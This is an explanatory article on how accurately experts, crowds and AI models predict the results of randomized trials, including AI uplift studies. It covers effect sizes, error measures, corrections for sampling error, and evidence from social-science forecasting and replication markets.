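# How Accurately Experts Predict the Results of AI Capability and Uplift Experiments

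## What it means to predict an experiment accurately

In 2025, economists and machine-learning specialists predicted that AI tools would cut the time experienced programmers needed for their tasks by nearly 40%. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports that in the trial, the tools increased that time by 19%.

A forecast of an experiment is a numerical prediction of a study's result, made before the forecaster can know it. People often make such predictions informally. DellaVigna and Pope (2016) point out in *Predicting Experimental Results* that an economist who advises a ministry to reword a letter is guessing the result of a trial that nobody has run. People rarely write these guesses down, so few learn how accurate theirs are. Scoring forecasts requires some terms from trial design and statistics.

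### Trials and effect sizes

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign participants or tasks either to get the treatment or to a control arm, which goes without it. The groups are therefore similar on average in everything else, so if their outcomes differ by more than chance would produce, the treatment caused the difference.

An uplift trial is a randomized trial in which the treatment is an AI system. Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with the system and what others achieve without it. It can be negative, and Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the term a misnomer because not all of the trials find an improvement. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, they interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such studies, who described control groups that vary a good deal. Some get only a search engine, while others get human experts or older software, and the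 same AI system can show a different uplift against each. A forecaster who assumes the wrong control group may therefore mispredict the result even with a perfect understanding of the AI.

A capability measurement tests what an AI system does by itself, usually as a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems. It has no control arm, and anyone with access can run the same benchmark on next year's model. Researchers repeating an uplift trial have to recruit new participants, who will probably be more used to AI by then. Someone forecasting a benchmark result predicts a score, often at a future date, and the naive guess is the latest score or a continuation of the trend. In an uplift trial, the forecaster predicts the difference between two groups, so the naive guess is no difference.

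The effect size is how much the treatment changed the outcome. If 40% of the control arm and 60% of the AI arm finish a task, the difference is 20 percentage points and the ratio is 1.5. No effect would be a difference of 0 or a ratio of 1. Halving and doubling are opposite effects, but their ratios (0.5 and 2) average 1.25 instead of 1. Statisticians therefore usually take logarithms of ratios before analysing them, as Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) explain in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of a standard handbook for medical reviews. Using logarithms also changes how forecasts are scored. If a treatment doubles output, a forecast of no change misses by 1 on the plain ratio and a forecast of a fourfold increase misses by 2, but the two misses are equal in logarithms. When a question is about time, forecasters need to know whether to predict the reduction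 in time or the increase in speed, because a task that takes 50% less time is done at twice the speed.

To compare outcomes measured in different units, researchers divide each difference by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individuals vary. On a test whose scores have an SD of 15 points, a gain of 3 points is 0.2 SD. Effects on this scale tend to be small. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) cite an average of 0.12 SD across 635 results from development programmes, and the 106 people they surveyed expected an average of 0.16 SD from three trials whose results were not yet available. The choice of SD also affects the size of a forecaster's error. An error of 3 points is 0.2 SD if the analyst divides by 15, but 0.3 SD if the analyst uses the SD of a more uniform group, such as 10. This choice therefore changes how much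 each study counts when errors are averaged across studies.

A trial covers only a sample, so its result is an estimate of the true effect. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of the difference between the two due to chance. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, and over many trials about 95% of such intervals contain the true effect. Dividing the interval's width by 3.92 gives the standard error, after taking logarithms of the endpoints if the effect is a ratio. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the programmers' trial, reports an interval from 2% to 39% more time, which gives a standard error of about 0.08 in logarithms.

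Pre-registration means that researchers file their design and planned analysis in a registry before they see the data, so that they cannot fit the plan to the result. Forecasts need the same protection. DellaVigna and colleagues want predictions collected before the results are known because of hindsight bias, the feeling that one already knew a finding after learning it. A pre-registered forecast therefore has a time stamp from before the result is known and a scoring rule that nobody may change later. The experiment itself may already have been run. DellaVigna and Pope ran theirs first so that they could show forecasters the results of three benchmark treatments. They left the monitoring to a script and a research assistant, and did not look at the remaining results until the academics had submitted their forecasts.

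### Measures of accuracy

Let *f* be the forecast and *r* the result of one study. The signed error, *f* − *r*, is positive when the forecast is too high. Its average over many studies is the forecaster's bias, in which overestimates and underestimates offset each other. The absolute error, |*f* − *r*|, ignores direction, so errors don't offset each other. The squared error, (*f* − *r*)², also ignores direction but gives large errors much more weight, so one error of 4 counts as much as sixteen errors of 1. Its average is the mean squared error, or MSE. The choice between absolute and squared error can affect what a careful forecaster reports. A forecaster minimises expected squared error by reporting the mean of the outcomes they think possible, weighted by probability, and minimises expected absolute error by reporting the median.

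A forecaster's average error means little without a benchmark. One benchmark is to predict an effect of zero for every study, and another is to predict, for each study, the average result of all the other studies. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) uses both. The second is usually harder to beat because it uses results that the forecaster did not have.

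Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the pairs of forecast and result fall along a straight line, regardless of how steep the line is. Rank-order correlation uses only the order of the forecasts and the order of the results. The slope of results on forecasts measures steepness, which is how much the result rises, on average, when the forecast rises by one unit. The ideal slope is 1. A slope of 0.5 means that forecasters have exaggerated the differences between studies by a factor of two. Shrinkage, which means moving each forecast towards zero or towards a typical effect, would then improve their forecasts.

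The average expert forecast in DellaVigna and Pope's study did not exaggerate the differences between treatments, although the reported slope of 0.53 can be misread as heavy exaggeration. That slope is for a line with the results on the horizontal axis and the forecasts on the vertical axis. Together with the reported correlation of 0.77, it implies a slope of about 1.1 (0.77² divided by 0.53) for the line that predicts results from forecasts, where a slope below 1 would indicate exaggeration.

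When forecasters give a range as well as a single number, they can be judged on interval coverage, the share of results that fall inside their ranges. About 80% of results should fall inside a forecaster's 80% intervals. Coverage alone is easy to game, since a forecaster could hit exactly 80% by giving absurdly wide ranges on four questions out of five and an absurdly narrow one on the fifth. It therefore also matters how wide the intervals are and whether the wide ones are on the harder questions.

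### Ranking and level

The table shows scores for three sets of forecasts for five hypothetical treatments, whose results are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first set doubles every result, the second is always zero, and the third uses the average of the other four results for each treatment.

| Forecasts | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error | MSE | Correlation | Slope of results on forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
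| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | +3 | 3 | 11 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −3 | 3 | 11 | undefined | undefined |
| 3.5, 3.25, 3, 2.75, 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.1 | −1 | −4 |

The forecaster who doubles everything has the order exactly right, and the correlation is perfect. The errors are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for an average of 3, and someone who knows nothing and always predicts zero makes errors of exactly the same size. Meanwhile the forecasts in the bottom row put the treatments in exactly the wrong order and still come twice as close. (The reversal is a quirk of the method: leaving out a large result lowers the average of the rest.)

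Ranking accuracy and level accuracy are separate, and a forecaster can have either without the other. Which one matters depends on the decision. A company that will run one of five treatments, all at the same cost, needs the ranking. An agency deciding whether any of the five is worth paying for needs to know the size of the effects. Forecasts that are all double the true effects are easy to correct, since halving them removes every error. But someone has to know to divide by two, and they can learn that only from scored earlier forecasts by similar people on similar questions.

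Which group of real forecasters looks more accurate can also depend on the measure. DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts and 762 online workers to predict how hard people would work at a tedious keyboard task under 15 different incentives. The online workers did much worse than the experts by absolute error but just as well by rank order. The average of the workers' forecasts had a rank-order correlation of 0.95 with the results, against 0.83 for the experts' average. Many of the workers had misjudged the general level of effort. In a revised version of the paper, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) fitted a model in which each forecaster is off by the same amount for every treatment, plus random noise. The better of two types guessed about 25 points too low on average and the worse type about 193 points too low, in a task where people typically scored around 1,900. They estimated that roughly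 a tenth of the experts and two thirds of the online workers belonged to the worse type. The registered plan named absolute error, squared error and the number of near hits as its measures of accuracy, and ranking was added later. The gap between 0.95 and 0.83 also rests on only 15 treatments, so it is weak evidence that the online crowd was actually better at ordering them.

### The trial's own sampling error

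The letter *r* has so far concealed a difficulty. The forecaster should be judged against the true effect, but nobody observes the true effect. What the scorer has is the trial's estimate, which equals *r* + *e*, where *e* is a chance error with an average of zero and a variance of SE². The squared error that the scorer computes is

(*f* − *r* − *e*)² = (*f* − *r*)² − 2(*f* − *r*)*e* + *e*²

If the forecast is unrelated to the chance error, the middle term averages zero and the last term averages SE². The measured squared error is therefore too large by SE² on average, and subtracting SE² corrects for this. For example, if the true effect is 0.10 SD, the forecast is 0.20 SD and the trial's standard error is 0.10 SD, the real squared error is 0.01 but the measured one averages 0.02. Even for a forecaster who predicted exactly 0.10 SD, the measured squared error would average 0.01 instead of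 0.

Vivalt applies the correction to forecasts by AI models. On 538 questions from 19 economics papers, it lowers the MSE of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, from 0.0236 to 0.0145, and the MSE of always predicting zero from 0.0474 to 0.0383. The correction subtracts the same amount from both, so it cannot change which forecaster is more accurate, but it lowers the model's MSE from 50% to 38% of the MSE of always predicting zero.

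In small trials, the correction for sampling error can account for most of a forecaster's MSE. The uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size, with two equal arms and a simple comparison of averages, has a standard error of about 0.19 SD, or about 0.036 when squared. Even someone who knew the true effect exactly would therefore have a larger MSE on such a trial than GPT-6 Astra's uncorrected MSE on the economics papers. One trial of that size is weak evidence that someone is a bad forecaster, unless the miss is very large. The forecasts for the programmers' trial missed by roughly eight standard errors, so the correction makes almost no difference there.

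Meteorologists have worked on the same problem, because thermometers and rain gauges also err. In *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, Naveau and Bessac (2018) build on a 2017 method by Christopher Ferro. In the simplest case, this method subtracts the variance of the observation error from the squared distance, as above. They also propose a steadier alternative that first pulls each noisy observation towards the typical value, which requires knowing how the true values are spread. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) applies Ferro's score to two records of past weather that disagree, for when nobody can say which is closer to the truth.

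The subtraction is correct on average over many studies, but for a single study the corrected figure can be negative. It also assumes that the chance errors average zero. That assumption fails if journals mainly publish trials whose estimates happened to be large, and forecasts then look more cautious than they were. The subtraction fails too if forecasters have seen pilot data that later went into the final estimate. Sampling error in the results pulls both correlations and the slope of forecasts on results towards zero. On average, it doesn't affect the slope of results on forecasts, which is a good reason to prefer that slope.

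### Three views

One view is that expert forecasts of experiments are informative because the average of many forecasts tracks the results closely enough to guide choices between treatments. A second view is that forecasters expect too much. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that behavioural scientists systematically overestimate how well interventions work and often predict no better than simple rules. The two views are compatible. In *Forecasting Social Science* (2025), DellaVigna and Vivalt found across 66 projects that forecasters overestimated effects on average, but that their average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect. A third view is that AI models can now forecast experiments well, including the size of the effects, and some of the newest evidence for this comes from Vivalt.

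## The view that expert forecasts of experiments are informative

The economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt have made the main case for collecting forecasts routinely. They argue that the average of a group's forecasts is informative enough to help researchers decide what to test and how much a result should surprise them. They don't claim that individual experts are reliable, and they accept that forecasts of interventions' effects tend to be too high.

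DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, imagine a team of behavioural researchers helping a city recruit a more diverse police force. The team has a dozen ideas for reaching minority applicants but only enough people to test three of them. If it has recorded forecasts for several years and tracked their accuracy, it can use new forecasts to choose the three. Forecasts also help with trials that find no effect, which journals tend to reject as uninteresting. Such a result is more interesting if most experts expected a large effect, and forecasts recorded beforehand are good evidence that they did.

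### Fifteen incentives for a dull task

The most detailed evidence for the average forecast comes from DellaVigna and Pope's keyboard experiment. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid each $1 to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, with one point for each pair. They randomly assigned 9,861 people to 18 versions of the task, about 550 to each. The instructions for each version differed in essentially one paragraph.

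DellaVigna and Pope wrote to 314 academics, and 208 gave a full set of forecasts. The forecasters could try the task themselves. They saw the average score for three versions: 1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with a bonus of 1 cent per 100 points, and 2,175 with 10 cents per 100 points. They then predicted the average score for the other 15. Five forecasters drawn at random would each receive $1,000 minus an amount proportional to their mean squared error, which gave all of them a financial reason to report the average scores they expected.

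| Incentive | Result | Average expert forecast | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents for reaching 2,000 points | 2,188 | 2,007 | −181 |
| 40 cents, to be lost below 2,000 points | 2,155 | 2,002 | −153 |
| 40 cents for reaching 2,000 points | 2,136 | 1,955 | −181 |
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 | 2,057 | −75 |
| 1 cent per 100 points, two weeks later | 2,004 | 1,933 | −71 |
| 50% chance of 2 cents per 100 points | 1,977 | 1,941 | −36 |
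| 1 cent per 100 points, four weeks later | 1,970 | 1,895 | −75 |
| 10 cents per 100 points to the Red Cross | 1,918 | 1,997 | +79 |
| 1 cent per 100 points to the Red Cross | 1,907 | 1,894 | −13 |
| 1% chance of $1 per 100 points | 1,896 | 1,967 | +71 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 | 1,657 | −226 |
| Message that many others scored over 2,000 | 1,848 | 1,877 | +29 |
| Promise of a comparison with others afterwards | 1,761 | 1,850 | +89 |
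| Request to try as hard as possible | 1,740 | 1,757 | +17 |
| 40 cents whatever the score | 1,602 | 1,709 | +107 |

The average forecast missed by a mean of 94 points, or 5% of the typical score. Sampling error explains little of that, because each result has a standard error of only about 27 points. The largest miss was for the bonus of 1 cent per 1,000 points, which comes to about 2 cents for the whole task. The experts, most of whom were economists, expected it to add 136 points to the score without a bonus, but it added 362. Perhaps they thought so small a payment would put people off. Their average forecast was also 150 to 180 points too low for each of the three bonuses that depended on reaching 2,000 points. In all, it was too low for eight of the nine treatments that paid participants for their score, and too high for five of the six that relied on something else.

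The 5% error looks small because it is a percentage of the total score, and people score 1,521 points even with no bonus. The standard errors imply that individual scores had an SD of about 640 points, so an error of 94 points is 0.15 SD. The experts still did well because the incentives had unusually large effects. They raised scores by 420 points on average, or about 0.66 SD, and the typical error was less than a quarter of that. Development programmes have an average effect of about 0.12 SD, so the same error in a forecast about one would be larger than the average effect.

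The experts ranked the treatments more accurately than they predicted the level of the scores. If the police team had needed to pick three of these 15 treatments and had chosen those with the highest average forecasts, it would have picked the 4 cents per 100 points, the 80-cent bonus and the 40 cents that participants could lose. Those three averaged 2,158 points, against 2,160 for the best possible three and 1,941 for all 15. This comparison ignores cost, and the top treatments were among the more expensive. Some of the experts' skill was knowing that people work harder for money. But among the nine treatments that paid for the score, the rank-order correlation between forecasts and results was still 0.70, and the experts put the other six in exactly the right order.

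### Why the average does better than its members

Individual experts missed by 169 points on average, much worse than the average forecast, which was more accurate than 96% of them. DellaVigna and Pope compare the experts with someone who guesses at random between 1,000 and 2,500 points and misses by 416, but that benchmark is easy to beat. A harder benchmark is to forecast 1,908, the average of the three scores shown in the survey, for every treatment, which misses by 129 points on average. A typical expert therefore did worse than a rule that needs no knowledge of psychology or economics, while the experts' average forecast did clearly better.

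The gain from averaging follows from an identity. Let *f*ᵢ be the forecast of expert *i*, *f̄* the average of all the forecasts, and *r* the result. Then

average of (*f*ᵢ − *r*)² = (*f̄* − *r*)² + average of (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)²

The left side is one expert's typical squared error. The first term on the right is the error the experts share, and the second is their disagreement. Averaging the forecasts removes only the disagreement. In DellaVigna and Pope's data, the left side is 49,822 and the shared error is 12,606, so disagreement accounts for 37,216, or about three quarters of the total.

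For a group of *n* experts picked at random, the disagreement term shrinks to 37,216/*n*. The expected squared error is then 20,049 for five experts and 14,467 for twenty. DellaVigna and Pope simulated such groups by drawing repeatedly from their 208 experts, and got 20,046 and 14,438. Averaging five forecasts therefore achieves 80% of the reduction in squared error that averaging can provide, which is a good reason to ask a handful of people instead of one, though asking hundreds adds very little.

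Adding more forecasters does not remove an error that they all share. Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, give the example of a civic honesty study in which researchers gave "lost" wallets to strangers and recorded how many tried to return them. Economists predicted return rates of 69% for wallets without money, 69% for wallets with $13 and 66% for wallets with $94. The actual rates were 39%, 57% and 66%. The economists were right about the $94 wallets, but they overestimated the rate for wallets without money by 30 percentage points and did not foresee that people would return wallets more often when they held more money.

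### Evidence from many projects

One experiment by two economists cannot show how good forecasts are in general. DellaVigna and Vivalt's Social Science Prediction Platform, launched in 2020, allows a broader test. Researchers post a survey about a study, and academics, practitioners or members of the public predict what it will find. *How can you use the Social Science Prediction Platform for development papers?* (McKenzie and Miguel, 2025) reports a median of 79 forecasts per completed project. By the arithmetic above, averaging that many forecasts cancels enough of the individual errors that the remaining error is mostly shared among forecasters.

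DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed every project that researchers put on the platform between 2020 and 2024. There were 100 of them, with 53,298 forecasts in total. The platform reports more than 4,700 forecasters. Results exist for 66 of the projects, which account for about 34,000 of the forecasts, according to *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), a survey that asked people to predict what the analysis would find.

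Researchers who collect forecasts have some reason to publish them when they make a finding look surprising, so the published record may make forecasters look less accurate than they are. The platform's data avoid this selection in the forecasts because they cover every project, but they only partly avoid it in the results, because a third of the projects have none. If studies that find nothing take longer to appear, the missing effects are smaller than those in the analysis, and forecasters overestimate effects by more than the analysis shows.

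The average forecast is "quite predictive", although too high, mostly in the sense that effects tend to be larger where forecasters expect them to be larger. Planning a trial also requires an accurate estimate of the effect's size. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect the trial is meant to detect, so a team that expects 0.2 SD when the truth is 0.1 SD will recruit a quarter of the people it needs. DellaVigna and Vivalt therefore recommend shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to accurate forecasters when planning an experiment.

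The meta-analysis by Evans and colleagues is broader. It covers 104 papers from 2015 onwards, with more than 3,000 outcomes and more than 41,000 forecasters, and includes only forecasts that the study's own researchers collected or helped collect. It is not fully independent of the platform's data. In an earlier presentation of the project, Evans, Toussaert and Imai count 24 studies that recruited forecasters through the platform.

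One of their tests resembles the police team's choice. They took pairs of policies that researchers had tested on the same outcome, and checked whether forecasters had favoured the one that did better. They combined the forecasts in six ways:

- the mean
- the median
- the most optimistic forecast
- the most pessimistic forecast
- the share of forecasters who preferred one policy
- the mean divided by the spread

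Some of these beat random guessing, but the keyboard experiment would lead one to expect much more accurate forecasts. Sampling error in the trials is probably part of the reason for the gap. If the true difference between two policies is as large as the standard error of the estimated difference, the trial ranks them correctly only about 84% of the time, and if the true difference is half that size, 69% of the time. Even a forecaster who knew the true effects exactly would match the trial's ranking no more often than that.

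Evans and colleagues also tested how well forecasts predicted the size of effects. Researchers normally test whether a result differs from zero by more than chance would explain. Evans and colleagues replaced zero with the average forecast and found that more results differed clearly from the forecast than from zero. Forecasts can still rank effects well when this happens, but someone who used the raw forecasts as estimates of size might often have done better to assume no effect.

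Collecting forecasts of experimental results is becoming more common. The Social Science Prediction Platform has grown to 150 studies and 76,313 predictions. After accepting a study design, the *Journal of Development Economics* encourages the authors to post it on the platform before outcome data are available. The Sloan and Russell Sage foundations have agreed that the platform will invite their new grantees to do the same. The Agency Fund's Prediction Tournament, which opens its first round in December 2026, offers $500,000 in a pilot competition to forecast the results of randomized trials, mainly with computational models.

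### Replication markets

Forecasters have also predicted whether published findings will hold up when other researchers repeat the study. They usually predict whether the replication will find an effect in the same direction as the original, with *p* < 0.05. (The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect.) Many of these projects use a prediction market, where people trade contracts whose value depends on the replication's result.

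Evans and colleagues describe the usual arrangement. Each contract pays $1 if the study replicates and nothing if it does not. The price starts at 50 cents, and every participant receives $50 to $100 to trade with. Participants can also bet against replication by selling contracts that they do not own. They trade with an automated market maker, a program that always offers a price and raises it as people buy. In the standard version, once traders have bought *q* more contracts than they have sold, the price is

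*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*q*/*b*))

where *b* is a constant that determines how many contracts it takes to move the price.

Suppose *b* is 100 and the first trader thinks a study has a 70% chance of replicating. The trader can buy about 85 contracts for about $51, which pushes the price from 50 to 70 cents. If the study replicates, the contracts pay $85, for a profit of $34. If it does not, the trader loses the $51. The expected profit, by the trader's own estimate, is about $8. Any further contract would cost more than the 70 cents the trader thinks it is worth. Someone who cares only about expected profit therefore stops buying when the price equals their own probability, which is why researchers read the price as a forecast. Traders who are cautious or run out of money stop earlier.

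Across such projects, Evans and colleagues report a correlation of 0.54 between market prices and replication outcomes, coded as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The correlation is 0.47 for simple surveys, which average the probabilities that people state. Squaring these figures shows that markets account for about 29% of the variation in outcomes and surveys for about 22%. The market's advantage is fairly small given the extra work of running one.

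Forecasts like these are useful when outcomes are uncertain, as they are in replication. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 claims (55%) replicated, so always predicting success would be right only slightly more than half the time. A project with limited funds could sensibly use market prices to decide which findings to check first. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) concludes that markets predict replication to some extent but are far from perfect, and that running the replications is much more informative.

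Replication forecasts are only indirect evidence about forecasts of new experiments. The forecaster has the original paper, with its effect size, sample and *p*-value, and can often spot a weak result from those alone. Asking whether a result will replicate, yes or no, also doesn't test whether forecasters can predict the size of the effect, since a replication that finds half the original effect counts as a success if the sample is large enough.

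### Small variations and new interventions

Unlike most forecasters, DellaVigna and Pope's knew the results of three versions of the same task, with the same kind of participants, and each new version changed one thing. Such variations are probably easier to forecast than a new programme in a new place.

But variations of one design can be hard to predict when several features change at once. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) studied a game in which players contribute to a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. In some versions, players can also pay to reduce others' earnings, usually to punish those who contribute little. The researchers varied 14 features of the game, such as its length and whether players could chat, and ran 360 versions with 7,100 participants.

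Punishment raised contributions fairly consistently, but its effect on the group's earnings depended heavily on the version of the game. In a second wave of 20 randomly chosen pairs of games, with and without punishment, it lowered a standardised measure of earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one case and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. Statistical models fitted to the first 320 versions predicted these new results better than laypeople or domain experts did. The features of the games interact, so a forecaster who understands each one separately can still get the combination wrong. For example, the benefit of a longer game depends on whether players can communicate. However, the models were fitted to results from hundreds of similar games, and nobody has such data before the first trial of a new intervention.

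The size of an effect is especially hard to predict for new interventions, and it is hard even when other studies of the same intervention exist. For 47 combinations of a development intervention and an outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, Vivalt predicted each study's result from a meta-analysis of the others. The predictions were off by 0.17 SD on average and 0.09 SD at the median, and some of that error is sampling error. Even an expert who correctly averaged the whole literature would therefore often be off by as much as a typical effect, because the same programme works differently in different places.

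In some projects on the platform, forecasters misjudged which treatment would work best or how large the effects would be. McKenzie and Miguel mention a trial of three ways to pay community health workers and their supervisors in Sierra Leone, where the most successful was not the one most forecasters had expected. Housing subsidies for refugees in Jordan had no effect or a negative effect on some main outcomes, and the effects were typically smaller than researchers and policy experts had predicted. McKenzie and Miguel chose these cases to show how forecasts can make results more interesting, so surprises are probably overrepresented among them.

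Their most instructive case is a study of three programmes to reduce irregular migration from The Gambia, which also had smaller effects than experts predicted. Irregular migration had already fallen by the time the programmes ran, after a change of government and changes in European asylum laws, and the pandemic overlapped with part of the follow-up period. Local experts still greatly overestimated irregular migration. A programme cannot prevent many departures if few people are leaving, so some of the error may have come from misjudging the control arm rather than the treatment. DellaVigna and Pope could rule out this kind of error by telling forecasters the score without a bonus, but nobody knows the control arm's result while a trial is still running.

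## The view that forecasters expect too much of interventions

Forecasts for field trials of new interventions are mostly too high, whereas misjudging the control arm can cause errors in either direction. Some researchers conclude from this that expert opinion can't replace running the trial. They point out that experts' forecasts are often less accurate than a prediction of no effect, and that experts change their minds little when they see discouraging evidence.

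### A telephone campaign in Pakistan

*Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* (Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues, 2023) reports 280 people's predictions of the results of a field trial in north-western Pakistan. Just over half were university faculty, and most of the others were graduate students or research staff. In the trial, households received automated calls with recorded messages from their provincial politicians. Some calls included a question that people could answer by pressing a key. In a follow-up call, some households heard how the politician had acted on the answers, while others heard only a thank-you.

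| Effect, in SD | Average forecast | Trial result | Pilot result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call, on opinion of the politician | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Call, on opinion of the government | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Call, on holding politicians accountable | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Responsive follow-up, on opinion of the politician | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Responsive follow-up, on opinion of the government | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
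| Responsive follow-up, on holding politicians accountable | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.05 |

The forecasts were too high for all six effects. They missed by 0.07 SD on average, while forecasts of zero would have missed by about 0.01 SD. But the forecasters' expectations were modest. Predicting 0.12 SD, the average for development programmes, for all six effects would have produced even larger errors.

If half of all programmes do nothing and the other half have an effect of 0.24 SD, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 0.12 SD. Ahrenshop and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer that a forecaster with no special insight should predict zero from the fact that about half of the randomized trials in economics find no significant effect.

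The forecasters had little reason to revise their forecasts after seeing pilot results, which weakens the more serious charge that they ignored evidence. After giving their forecasts, they learned that a pilot with one politician and 1,200 households had found no significant effects. They could then revise, but they remained too optimistic. A comparison of two groups of 600 households has a standard error of about 0.06 SD, so the pilot would usually miss an effect of the size they expected. Its estimates for the call averaged 0.05 SD, close to the average forecast of 0.07 SD.

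The evidence that experts resist bad news comes from forecasts of compliance, meaning how many households would answer the phone and how many of those would answer the politician's question. Forecasters expected 49% to answer the phone and 51% of those to answer the question, but the actual figures were 73% and 24%. About half of the forecasters had seen the pilot's results before making these predictions. Among those who said they were unfamiliar with research on information technology in government, forecasters who had seen the results expected 40% to answer the question, compared with 56% for those who hadn't. Self-declared experts expected 53% whether or not they had seen the results.

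The experts responded less to the pilot's results, but only in one of the two compliance forecasts. The people who had seen those results had also answered the survey's questions in a different order, which may have affected their answers. The experts may also have had good reason not to react, because the pilot's failure to change opinions was not evidence of how many people pressed a key.

### Comparisons with simple rules

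Dillon Bowen tested a wider range of forecasts in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, using five datasets with 640 forecasters. Three of the datasets concern nudges, small changes to how people encounter a choice, such as a reminder. Two of these come from megastudies that Katherine Milkman and colleagues ran, one on gym attendance and one on flu vaccination. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines a megastudy as a massive field experiment that tests many treatments at the same time in one large sample. The third comes from Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, who collected 126 trials from two of the largest US nudge units, teams that test nudges for governments.

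| Study | Forecasters | Average forecast | Average result | Forecasters' MSE | MSE of predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 ways to encourage gym visits | 90 practitioners | 2.5 extra visits a week | about 0.17 | 6.02 | 0.03 |
| 22 text messages about flu vaccination | 24 professors and graduate students | 4.5 extra vaccinations per 100 people | 2.1 | 64.24 | 4.80 |
| 126 nudge-unit trials | 237 researchers and practitioners | 4.98 percentage points | 1.61 | 54.59 | 7.48 |

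The practitioners expected about 15 times the actual effect on gym visits, and they significantly overestimated every one of the 53 treatments.

Bowen scored the forecasts one by one, which gives a larger error than scoring their average, but even the average would have done worse than predicting zero. The squared error of an average forecast cannot be smaller than the square of its bias. The estimated biases were 2.32 visits, 2.41 vaccinations and 3.37 percentage points, and their squares (5.4, 5.8 and 11.4) are all larger than the MSE of predicting zero. The comparison is least certain for the flu messages, where the 95% interval for the bias runs from 0.33 to 5.90.

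In the keyboard experiment, the economists' average forecast clearly beat two simple rules, though their individual forecasts did not. Bowen predicted each score by drawing straight lines between the three scores that the economists had seen, as if people cared only about how much they earned per point. This rule had an MSE of 49,865, almost the same as the 49,884 for the economists' individual forecasts. A version that assumed people work as hard for the Red Cross as for themselves had an MSE of 34,639. The economists' average forecast had a squared error of only 12,606.

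The fifth dataset contains forecasts by 76 psychologists of whether 44 published findings would replicate. They gave the average finding a 54% chance, and Bowen estimates that the true figure was 32%. Their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.31. Lower scores are better, so they did worse than if they had given every finding a 50% chance, which scores 0.25. Giving every finding a 2.5% chance, as if all published psychology were false, also scores 0.31.

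The UCLA Anderson Review describes two tournaments in which academics forecast social trends rather than experimental results. On average, the academics were no more accurate than simple statistical methods such as historical averages.

A rule can have a smaller error than experts' forecasts and still lead to bad decisions. The flu messages raised vaccinations by 2.1 per 100 people, so a forecast of zero was too low by 2.1, and the scientists' average forecast was too high by 2.4. The errors are similar, but a retailer that believed the forecast of zero would not have sent the messages.

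Forecasters who expect too much of interventions can still identify the best one, but in a later megastudy they did not. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) tested eight sets of text messages about COVID-19 boosters in a trial with 3.66 million pharmacy patients. A plain reminder raised the share who got a booster within 30 days by 1.01 percentage points, and a reminder that offered a free ride to the pharmacy raised it by 0.97. Judging by the standard errors, the ride probably added no more than about 0.2 points. Both behavioural scientists and laypeople had predicted that the free ride would do better than the other messages. Policymakers who relied on those forecasts would have paid for rides that added little or nothing. Milkman and colleagues conclude that policymakers need more experiments of this kind.

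### Why forecasts run high

One common explanation is publication bias. Suppose a treatment has a true effect of 0.10 SD, researchers test it in many trials with a standard error of 0.10 SD, and journals publish only significant positive results. Only estimates above 0.196 SD are then published, and they average about 0.25 SD. A forecaster who had read every paper would expect two and a half times the true effect. van Zwet (2023) uses a large database of clinical trials to calculate how much a typical trial overestimates the true effect at a given *p*-value, and warns that trials in many other fields are also too small to detect the effects they study.

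Overestimating effects can lead to more overestimates. *Politicizing mask-wearing* points out that researchers who expect too large an effect run studies that are too small, and that the statistically significant results of such studies tend to be exaggerated. If journals then favour those results, later forecasters will also expect too much.

If publication bias is the main cause, people who have seen many unpublished results should overestimate less. In the nudge-unit data, forecasters who had run more than five trials overestimated by 2.2 percentage points, those who had run one to five by about 2.9, and those who had run none by about 3.6. This pattern fits the publication-bias explanation, although the differences could be due to chance. Even the most experienced forecasters expected more than twice the actual effect.

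Ahrenshop and colleagues doubt this explanation because readers see plenty of null results. In three leading political science journals, between a third and a half of the articles on randomized trials reported no significant main effect. But this doesn't show that journals print null results as readily as positive ones.

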